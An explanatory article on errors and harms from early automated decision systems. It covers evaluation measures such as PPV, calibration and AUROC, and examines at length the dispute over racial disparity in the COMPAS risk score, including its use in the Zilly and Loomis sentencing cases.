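# Harms from early AI products in sentencing, medicine and autopilots

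## What these products were and how their errors are counted

From the 1990s to the early 2020s, courts, hospitals, airlines and car makers began routinely using a first generation of automated systems that estimated risks, read medical images, suggested treatments or operated a vehicle's controls. Some makers advertised artificial intelligence, while others sold something closer to a questionnaire or an aeroplane with new software. There are unusually full records of what went wrong with eight of these systems.

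Courts use *risk scores*, numbers or categories that estimate how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as a new arrest. Judges and parole boards see them when deciding on pretrial release, sentences or supervision afterwards. The idea is older than the software, and according to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), prisons and probation services have used actuarial methods, which sort people by what happened to similar people in the past, since the early 1980s. Medicine adopted a wider mix of products, from image readers to alarms. In aircraft and cars, the software moves the controls itself.

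| System | What it does | How it works | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (US courts) | Scores a defendant's risk of a new arrest | Statistical score | Advises |
| Computer-aided detection (breast screening) | Marks suspicious spots on X-ray images | Early machine learning on image features that engineers chose | Advises |
| IBM Watson for Oncology | Ranks treatments for a cancer patient | Machine learning, with invented patients among its training cases | Advises |
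| Epic Sepsis Model (hospital wards) | Warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Statistical score | Advises |
| TruDi (sinus surgery) | Shows the surgeon where an instrument is inside the head | Navigation software with a machine-learning component | Advises |
| Airbus A330 flight computers | Turn the pilots' commands into movements of the controls, within limits | Hand-written rules | Acts |
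| MCAS (Boeing 737 MAX) | Pushes the nose down when a sensor shows the wing meeting the air too steeply | Hand-written rules | Acts |
| Tesla Autopilot | Steers and controls speed | Machine learning for vision, with hand-written code around it | Acts, under a driver's watch |

### Rules, scores and learned models

A hand-written rule is an instruction that a person writes directly, such as "if the sensor reads above this value, move that control surface." For a statistical score, a researcher picks a few factors and the form of the equation, usually a weighted sum, then calculates the weights from records of past cases. In machine learning, the researcher specifies less of the equation's form. The computer fits many candidate functions to the data and keeps the one with the smallest error. The resulting function may be too complex for anyone to understand.

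Most arguments about AI in the courts are about statistical scores. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concluded that most instruments used worldwide appear to rely on classical statistics, not machine learning. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, publishes little about how the score works, but outsiders who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a linear regression. The Public Safety Assessment, another prominent American score, adds up nine factors whose weights seem to come from a logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The reviewers could identify only one machine-learning tool in real use, a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations give mixed results on whether machine learning would predict crime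 any better, possibly because data on a person's age, record, pending charges and job status contain few complicated patterns for the newer methods to find.

Whether all these products count as AI is a question of law as well as wording. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, exclude software that only executes rules written by people, and they seem to exclude long-established regression methods too. Yet they count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although those also ran on rules supplied by human experts. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that an earlier version of the guidelines added to the confusion. Under the Commission's definition, MCAS would not count as AI and COMPAS would be a doubtful case. People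 harmed by the software have little reason to care about the label, but it matters when someone uses a crash that involved no machine learning to draw lessons about machine learning.

### Advising a person and acting alone

The court and hospital products give advice, so a risk score has no effect until a judge acts on it. The European Commission similarly distinguishes a recommendation, which awaits a human's evaluation, from a decision, which the system applies automatically. The flight computers act directly, as when MCAS moved a surface on the aircraft's tail without any command from the pilots. Tesla Autopilot also acts directly, but as *driver assistance*, which means the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

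This difference determines what counts as proof of harm. A score, right or wrong, has no effect if the judge disregards it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore ask separately how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and whether judges who see its output decide differently. A good answer to one question does not settle the others. The opposite of disregarding a tool is automation bias, the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow a machine's output or miss what it fails to flag. When a system acts rather than advises, its errors take effect immediately, and a pilot or driver may have only seconds to notice and undo them.

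### Overreach and proxies

*Overreach* means using or selling a system for a decision, population or condition for which nobody built or adequately tested it. An example is using a working bathroom scale, made for adults, to check whether a premature baby has gained forty grams overnight.

Buyers and sellers can both be at fault when these products fail. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported failures of supposedly intelligent products into types, and includes examples of fault on each side. Among buyers, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches. Among sellers, Amazon offered a service, Rekognition, that produced 28 false matches when the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used the default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots.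 Amazon answered that police should require a confidence of 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues counter that Amazon had used 80% or 85% in its own promotion, and that the advice to go higher was in manuals that users did not read.

A *proxy* is a recorded quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. Courts want to know about future crime, but they have to use arrests or convictions as proxies. Many crimes never reach the police, and the gap between crime and arrest varies with police resources in a given place and year. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that predict failure to appear in court, which a clerk can record reliably however the neighbourhood is policed.

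Proxies also distort the error counts, since errors can only be counted against a standard of truth. Researchers used to call this the "gold standard". *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that many now prefer "reference standard" because these standards have sometimes proved doubtful. If the standard is arrest, a "false positive" may be a person who committed a crime but was not arrested.

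### Counting errors in a group of 1,000

Take an invented screening test and 1,000 people, of whom 50 have the disease. The *base rate*, the share of the group that has the outcome whatever the test shows, is 5%. The test flags 40 of the 50 sick people and misses 10. Of the 950 healthy people it wrongly flags 95 and clears 855. The standard measures, which Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, set out with a prostate cancer example, then come to:

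- *Sensitivity*, the share of people with the outcome whom the test correctly flags: 40 / 50 = 80%. The 10 it misses are false negatives.
- *Specificity*, the share of people without the outcome whom it correctly leaves alone: 855 / 950 = 90%.
- *False positive rate*, the share of people without the outcome whom it wrongly flags: 95 / 950 = 10%, which is always 100% minus the specificity.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 40 / (40 + 95) = about 30%.

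So the test has a false positive rate of 10%, yet 70% of its alarms are wrong. The 95 people flagged by mistake are 10% of all the healthy people and 70% of all the people flagged. Much of the dispute over COMPAS is about which of these two totals the mistakes should be divided by.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide. The invented test is right for 895 of 1,000 people, or 89.5%, but a test that never flagged anyone would score 95%.

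Now keep the test exactly as it is and change only the people.

| Base rate | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 of 1,000) | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% (50 of 1,000) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% (200 of 1,000) | 160 | 80 | 67% |

The general formula is PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]. When the outcome is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so the PPV is low. Germany's public health institute calculated that a rapid Covid test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity had a PPV of 2.0% when 5 people in 10,000 had the virus and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 did. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats this example and reports a test of 30 physicians and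 56 students on eight similar problems. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the participants answered incorrectly, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The sample was small, with physicians from only two hospitals, but older studies of physicians found much the same, so a doctor or judge who receives a flag may well greatly overestimate the chance that it is correct.

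The table simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice, these can also change when the test is used on a different population. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between the base rate and either sensitivity or specificity.

### Cut-offs, ranking and calibration

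Most risk models produce a number, which becomes a flag only once somebody picks a cut-off. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate the effect of that choice using data on 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. They looked at PSA density, the level of a protein in the blood divided by the size of the prostate. A cut-off of 0.05 caught 99.6% of the significant cancers but cleared only 3% of the men without one. A cut-off of 0.15 caught 72% and cleared 57%. Nobody can choose the right cut-off from statistics alone, because it depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy.

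The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. One review of six pretrial risk instruments found values from 0.64 to 0.73, while a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant reached 0.91 in a test by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model "useful", because the measure does not reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. It also does not reflect the size of the probabilities, so dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, although even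 a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe.

Checking a model's calibration catches this. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give an example from heart disease. Two British models had almost the same AUROC in 2 million patients. The first, with an AUROC of 0.771, was well calibrated, while the second, with a slightly better 0.776, overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and the second would select 206, so using the second would lead to overtreatment.

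Calibration often fails when a model is moved from a place where the disease is common to one where it is rare. It can also fail in a place where the model is already used. *Developing clinical prediction models* reports that EuroSCORE, a 1999 model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, consistently overestimated deaths in data from 2001 to 2011, and that the error grew over time.

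### What each kind of evidence can prove

Official accident investigations can tie a harm to a system more firmly than any other evidence. Investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and access to the maker's engineers, and can often reconstruct what the software did second by second. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that, under the international rules for aviation, their sole objective is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the NTSB (2017), the federal board that investigates transport accidents, defines its inquiries as fact-finding "with no adverse parties". An investigation cannot supply a rate of harm, because it covers the flight that crashed and does not count the flights that the same software kept in the air.

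Randomized trials can measure a system's average effect. Researchers randomly choose which patients' or defendants' cases use the system, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the system. These trials can show harm or benefit across hundreds of cases, but they will usually miss rare disasters, and their results hold only for the product and place tested. Few such trials exist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi know of only one field trial of a risk score with real judges.

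*External validation* tests a system on people or places not used to build it. The testers apply the model as its makers specified it, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* stresses that this means not refitting it. Performance usually drops. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling any model "validated", because accuracy varies with time and place and many validation studies are too small to measure it well. A good external validation can prove that a product is inaccurate at a given hospital, as happened with the Epic model, but it cannot prove that the inaccuracy caused a patient's death, because that depends on what the staff did with the alerts.

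Before-and-after studies compare outcomes in the years before and after a system arrived. Unlike validation, they cover real decisions, but laws, staff and crime rates also change in those years, so the system may not have caused the difference. Matching each case with a similar one from elsewhere reduces this doubt but does not remove it.

Journalists audit a system by obtaining records and calculating its errors from them, sometimes when the maker has refused to publish any error figures. Their calculations can be as good as a scientist's, but their choice of error measure is a weak point. They also look for failures, so a collection of press cases shows what can go wrong but not how often.

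Many lawsuits settle without a finding on whether the allegations are true. They are useful as evidence mostly because courts can force disclosure. When Idaho cut the care allowances of people with disabilities, officials called the formula a trade secret. A class action forced its disclosure, which revealed that the formula's designers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Raji and colleagues describe the case at length.

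Unverified incident reports are the weakest evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives several hundred thousand a year about medical devices, and they may be incomplete, inaccurate, late or biased, according to its *Device Adverse Event Overview*. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* says they cannot be used to calculate how often a device fails or to compare devices, and a report alone does not show that the device caused the injury. Reports can still alert a regulator to a problem that nobody was looking for. The case against TruDi rests largely on such reports and on lawsuits.

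## Racial disparity in COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the most widely used risk scores in the United States. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in 1998. Its score for *recidivism*, a return to crime, came into use in 2000, and by 2018 officials had assessed more than a million people with COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Northpointe based the concept on an older questionnaire, the LSI-R, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. COMPAS uses facts that cannot change, such as past arrests, and circumstances that can, such as work and drug use, so staff can also use it to plan treatment.

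In Broward County, Florida, the source of most of the public data, pretrial staff usually fill in the questionnaire with the defendant on the day of jailing or the day after. It has 137 items. Some come from official records. Others are for the defendant to answer, including whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many friends take illegal drugs, and how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. The software combines groups of answers into subscales, then adds these up with the defendant's age. The company's formula for the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce from its documentation, amounts to:

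raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Noncompliance includes being on probation or parole at the time of the offence. Most of the argument is about the general recidivism score, which has the same form but uses criminal involvement and drug use in place of violence and noncompliance. Northpointe keeps the weights and the rules for turning answers into subscales secret.

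Finally, the software compares the raw score with those of a local population and reports a number from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 7 means that a person ranks between the 60th and 70th percentiles of the comparison group, not that they have a 70% chance of a new arrest.

COMPAS does not use race as an input, but its scores can still correlate with race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a formula that gives younger people higher scores will, other things being equal, give black defendants higher scores on average.

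### ProPublica's audit

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS whose subtitle described the software as "biased against blacks". There was little earlier work to check it against. ProPublica's technical companion, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk instruments. Most had only one or two American validation studies, often conducted by the instrument's developers. One of the reviewers told the reporters that she could find no substantial set of American studies on racial bias.

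The reporters chose Broward because it is a large county that uses COMPAS for pretrial release, and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people with pretrial scores. Then they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as a recidivist if he or she was arrested again within two years, the period given in Northpointe's guide. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

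To count errors, the reporters kept 7,214 defendants they believed they had followed for long enough, and grouped medium and high scores as "higher" risk. These are their results for the two largest racial groups.

**Black defendants**

| | Low score | Higher score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |

**White defendants**

| | Low score | Higher score | Total |
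|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate comes from the top row of each table. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) had a higher score, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate comes from the bottom row. Among defendants with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants (532 of 1,901) had received a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants (461 of 966). ProPublica's charge of bias rests mainly on these four percentages.

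The positive predictive value, calculated from the "higher score" column, is the share of defendants with higher scores who had a new arrest. It was 63% for black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). By this measure, a higher score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, and ProPublica reported that too.

When the reporters counted only high scores as a flag, rather than medium and high scores together, the false positive rate was still higher for black defendants (16%) than for white defendants (5%). On the violence score, the rates were 38% and 18%, and only 20% of all the people with a higher violence score were later arrested for a violent crime. ProPublica also cites a 2006 study that found a similar gap with another tool, the LSI-R. Among 532 men in a work-release programme, the LSI-R wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans and 27.7% of whites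 as high risk.

ProPublica's audit used only bail-stage scores, not sentencing scores, and discarded the parole scores. It compared predictions with later arrests, but did not compare sentences or measure what any judge did after seeing a score. Some later accounts overlook this, including *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article that infers from the error rates that more white recidivists "received a lighter sentence or were granted parole".

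### The replies

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* states that Northpointe "unequivocally rejects the ProPublica conclusion of racial bias". The company reanalysed the same data and measured how often a given label was wrong. In ProPublica's tables, 37% of the black defendants with higher scores had no new arrest, compared with 41% of the white defendants, so a higher score was, if anything, wrong slightly more often for white defendants. Measuring errors this way is useful in practice because a judge at a bail hearing knows the score but not who will be arrested later. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants in the tables.

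Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, two criminal justice researchers and an official of the federal courts' administrative office, wrote a longer rebuttal, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They said they were not advocating COMPAS or endorsing risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a badly done study would scare legislators away from tools that could help reduce imprisonment, and that judges would go back to unaided judgment, which the three consider less accurate and possibly more biased.

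They took their definition of bias from the published standards for educational and psychological tests. Under these, a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. A difference in average scores is not enough. Using 5,278 of ProPublica's black and white defendants, they found an AUROC of 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. The share with a new arrest rose with the risk category in much the same way:

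| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Once their regression included the score, adding the defendant's race did not significantly improve the prediction. This is good evidence that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward, at least with arrest as the outcome.

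Their criticism of the false positive rates is weaker, and their own tables confirm ProPublica's arithmetic. They objected that ProPublica had forced a three-category score into two, and recalculated the errors with each possible cut-off. With medium and high together, they got false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. With high alone, they got 14% and 5%. They stress that the rates fall when the cut-off moves up, which is true, but the rate for black defendants goes from about twice the rate for white defendants to almost three times.

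Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales on, and for, people under supervision after their cases had ended. COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial defendants, which predicts outcomes such as failure to appear in court. They thought this objection alone discredited the audit. But ProPublica did not choose the population. Broward County was giving the recidivism scales to people who had not yet been convicted, so if the objection is right, the county was using the scales beyond their intended purpose, and ProPublica audited the results.

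The score also fell short of the critics' own standard when applied to women. ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did, so the label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sells a version for women, which Broward did not use.

### Why both sets of figures can be right

The two sides divided the same counts of mistaken flags, 805 and 349, by different totals. When two groups have different base rates, a score with equal PPV in both groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal sensitivity, unless every flag is correct. Chouldechova (2017) showed this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using one equation that follows from the definitions.

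Take a group of N people, and let p be the base rate, here the share who will have a new arrest.

1. There are p × N people who will have a new arrest. The score flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity, so the number of correct flags is sensitivity × p × N.
2. With a PPV of 61%, there are 39 wrong flags for every 61 correct ones. In general, wrong flags = correct flags × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate is wrong flags divided by the people who will not have a new arrest, of whom there are (1 − p) × N.

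Putting the first two lines into the third, N cancels:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

Suppose a score worked equally well for black and white defendants in Broward, with a PPV of 0.61 and a sensitivity of 0.63 in both groups. The product of the last two factors would then be (0.39 / 0.61) × 0.63 = 0.403 for both groups. Only the base rates would differ, at 51.4% for black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants.

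| | p / (1 − p) | Shared factor | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 0.514 / 0.486 = 1.06 | 0.403 | 43% |
| White defendants | 0.394 / 0.606 = 0.65 | 0.403 | 26% |

This even-handed score would therefore still produce a gap of about 17 percentage points. A group with more future arrests gets more flags. If the same share of flags is wrong in each group, that group also gets more wrong flags, and these fall on a smaller pool of people who will not have a new arrest. The real gap was 21 points, partly because COMPAS was more sensitive for black defendants. It flagged 72% of the black defendants who had a new arrest and 52% of the white ones.

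Designers can change how the errors are distributed but cannot remove the conflict. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the black false positive rate to the white rate, while holding PPV at the white level of 59%, would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to a new arrest. COMPAS missed 28%. Designers could instead let PPV differ by race, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race. Even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, but with separate cut-offs, two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

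The equation does not make the disparity harmless. If a court gave everyone with a higher score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants who would not have a new arrest would be (maximum − minimum) × (black FPR − white FPR). With a range of zero to ten days in jail and Broward's error rates, black defendants in this group would spend about two more days in jail on average than white defendants. A score that passes Northpointe's test could therefore still lead to unequal treatment. More serious criminal records do not fully explain the gap, which persisted among defendants with similar numbers of prior offences and among those facing only misdemeanour charges.

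### The impossibility theorem

The equation concerns a score with a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, when people use them as probabilities. They ask for three things:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
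- *Balance for the negative class*: people who will not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who will have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

Northpointe's defenders had shown that COMPAS roughly meets the calibration condition, while ProPublica's complaint was about balance. The theorem is that no method of assigning scores can satisfy all three conditions unless the prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate.

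Let x be the average score of people who will not have the outcome and y the average score of people who will, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will have the outcome. Dividing by the group's size gives (1 − p)x + py = p, where p is the share of the group who will have the outcome. This rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means that everyone who will have the outcome scores 1 and everyone who will not scores 0.

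Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the exceptions. The result applies to any method of estimating risk, including a judge's own estimates made without software.

The theorem does not settle which condition to give up, and the researchers who proved it deliberately made no recommendation. It seems reasonable to decide based on what the score is used for. If a high score leads to jail, a false positive takes away someone's liberty, but if it leads to a place in a support programme, a mistakenly low score denies someone help. Unequal false positive rates do not prove that Northpointe built racial prejudice into its formula, because almost any calibrated score would show some imbalance in a county with Broward's arrest rates.

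### Arrests are not crimes

The analysis above treats arrest rates as rates of offending, though arrests undercount crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

The undercount could by itself create a difference between the groups only if police caught black and white offenders at different rates. If the two groups in fact reoffended at the same rate, police would have had to catch white reoffenders about three-quarters as often as black ones (39 / 51 = 0.76) to produce the recorded base rates of 51% and 39%. The Broward records cannot show whether anything like this happened, because they do not include crimes for which nobody was arrested. The tests by Northpointe and by Flores and colleagues would not reveal it either, because a score that accurately predicted arrests would pass them even if those arrests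 reflected biased policing. Flores and colleagues wrote that the racial difference in arrest rates reflects the behaviour of both defendants and the criminal justice system.

### A mistake in ProPublica's follow-up

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) first reported a problem with ProPublica's two-year file, which researchers had already used for three years. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, plotted the dates on which Broward had scored the defendants and noticed that the file included people scored too recently to have two years of follow-up. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so only defendants scored by 1 April 2014 had a full follow-up. Among those scored later, the reporters had correctly dropped people with no new arrest, but they had kept 998 people who already had one.

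These extra recidivists raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Removing them changes some of the disputed figures and leaves others alone.

| | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
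| Sensitivity | 72% | 72% | 52% | 51% |

The error did not affect the data on people with no new arrest, so the false positive rates, which depend only on those people, stay the same. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. But correcting the error lowers the PPVs considerably, and a higher score is then wrong about half the time. The gap in PPV between the races also widens, from about 4 points to 6, which slightly weakens Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value. Both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had analysed the faulty data without noticing the error.

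The correction does not resolve the conflict between the two standards of fairness, because the corrected base rates are still 13 points apart. Barenstein also could not find out why ProPublica had left out 756 people at the end of its list, or what happened to the records of defendants who died or moved out of Florida.

### How much age explains

As further evidence of bias, ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests. Rudin and colleagues think this result arose because the regression handled age badly.

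They tried to recover the effect of age from the scores. According to the company's documentation, age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a raw score. The lowest scores at each age should therefore belong to people with no previous record and the least risky answers to everything else, so a line along the bottom of a plot of score against age should show what age contributes. The documentation describes a straight line, but the line they found bends. The general score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

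They then subtracted this curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left from defendants' criminal histories, with and without race. Knowing a defendant's race hardly helped, reducing the typical error in their best model from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after allowing for age and criminal history. They also report that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

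Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as assuming a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published model sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Their criticism still partly holds, because the middle band treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, and any age difference between the races within a band could show up as an effect of race. A similar regression by Chouldechova does use a straight line, and it put the odds of a false flag 1.72 times higher for black defendants after adjustment. Missing data is a larger limit on Rudin and colleagues' analysis. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use that go into the general score, and they say that only the company could verify their reconstruction.

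Whether to adjust for criminal history at all is also debatable. Comparing defendants with similar records makes sense to people who think past arrests fairly reflect past conduct, but those who think heavier policing produced some of those records will see the adjustment as hiding part of the problem.

Rudin and colleagues were more troubled by the secrecy of COMPAS than by race. They were surprised by how weakly the scores depended on criminal history, and wondered whether answers about jobs and money had more influence. They also found that some defendants with long or serious records had the lowest possible score, including a man with a history of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. These could be data-entry errors, but nobody outside the company can check. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, after his COMPAS score was miscalculated. He found the wrong entry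 on his form but could not get the decision changed, because he could not show how much the entry had affected his score.

### Whether the score beats a guess

A secret formula would be easier to defend if it predicted much better than the alternatives. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS did, using the Broward data. They recruited 400 people through an online marketplace for small jobs, showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later paper that repeated the experiment, summarizes the result: the original participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple linear model using only a defendant's age and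 number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Equivant says that COMPAS does not use 137 inputs to predict recidivism, because most of the items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The list of subscales that Rudin and colleagues compiled supports this claim, showing that the general score uses 26 items in addition to the two ages. COMPAS is therefore less elaborate than critics often suggest, but this does not explain why a model with two inputs predicts recidivism just as well. The company also objected that the two researchers had not tested their model on an independent sample.

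Other critics argued that the experiment had made the task too easy for people. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the participants saw only a few relevant facts and got feedback on their answers, which "loaded the deck" in their favour. A real case file is full of irrelevant detail, and none of the participants was a judge deciding a real case. The later experiment by Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) gave the criticism some support. They found almost the same near-tie when they copied the original conditions, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets. Scientific American reported that researchers from the original study contested those results. Still, the replication suggests that the near-tie is real for the Broward task but shouldn't be extended to risk scores in general.

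The two-input model is harder for Equivant to answer because it doesn't depend on how well people guess. Under the company's rule of thumb, an AUROC of 0.70 or more is satisfactory and anything from 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate. Flores and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.71 for COMPAS in Broward. ProPublica got 66.4% on a related measure that accounts for the time until arrest, and Northpointe's own earlier study had reported 68%. The score does sort people by risk, but not very accurately. In Barenstein's corrected version of the data, ProPublica's cut-off gives the right answer for 66% of defendants, compared with 64% for predicting that nobody would be arrested again.

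## What risk scores did to actual sentences

Judges rarely explain how much a COMPAS score influenced a sentence, but James Babler, a judge in Barron County, Wisconsin, did. In February 2013 he sentenced Paul Zilly, a 48-year-old construction worker with a methamphetamine habit, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for crime in general. Angwin and colleagues report that Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be" in court. He threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

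A public defender appealed and called as a witness Tim Brennan, the statistician who had co-founded Northpointe and designed COMPAS. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and had wanted "to stay away from the courts". He had since become less opposed to its use there, but he still disliked the idea of a judge using COMPAS as the sole evidence for a decision. That November Babler cut the prison term to 18 months, and said he would probably have chosen 18 months originally if he had not had the score.

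By the judge's account, the score added six months to Zilly's first sentence, which would otherwise have been 18 months in prison. The score therefore explains only part of the gap between that sentence and the plea deal, which was for a year in jail.

### State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court settled whether judges in the state could use COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three more serious charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three risk scales. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on the defendant, included these scores with a warning that they are not meant to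 determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. Judge Scott Horne nonetheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation.

Accounts of Loomis's sentence differ. Angwin and colleagues report eight years and six months in prison. According to the court record, he received four years for fleeing and a further seven for driving the car, with six of the eleven years to be spent in prison and five under supervision after release.

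Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. A court must base a sentence on accurate information, and he said he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe keeps its formula secret. The justices answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed any wrong answers. This is a weak safeguard. In his parole case, Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong entry, but finding it did not help him.

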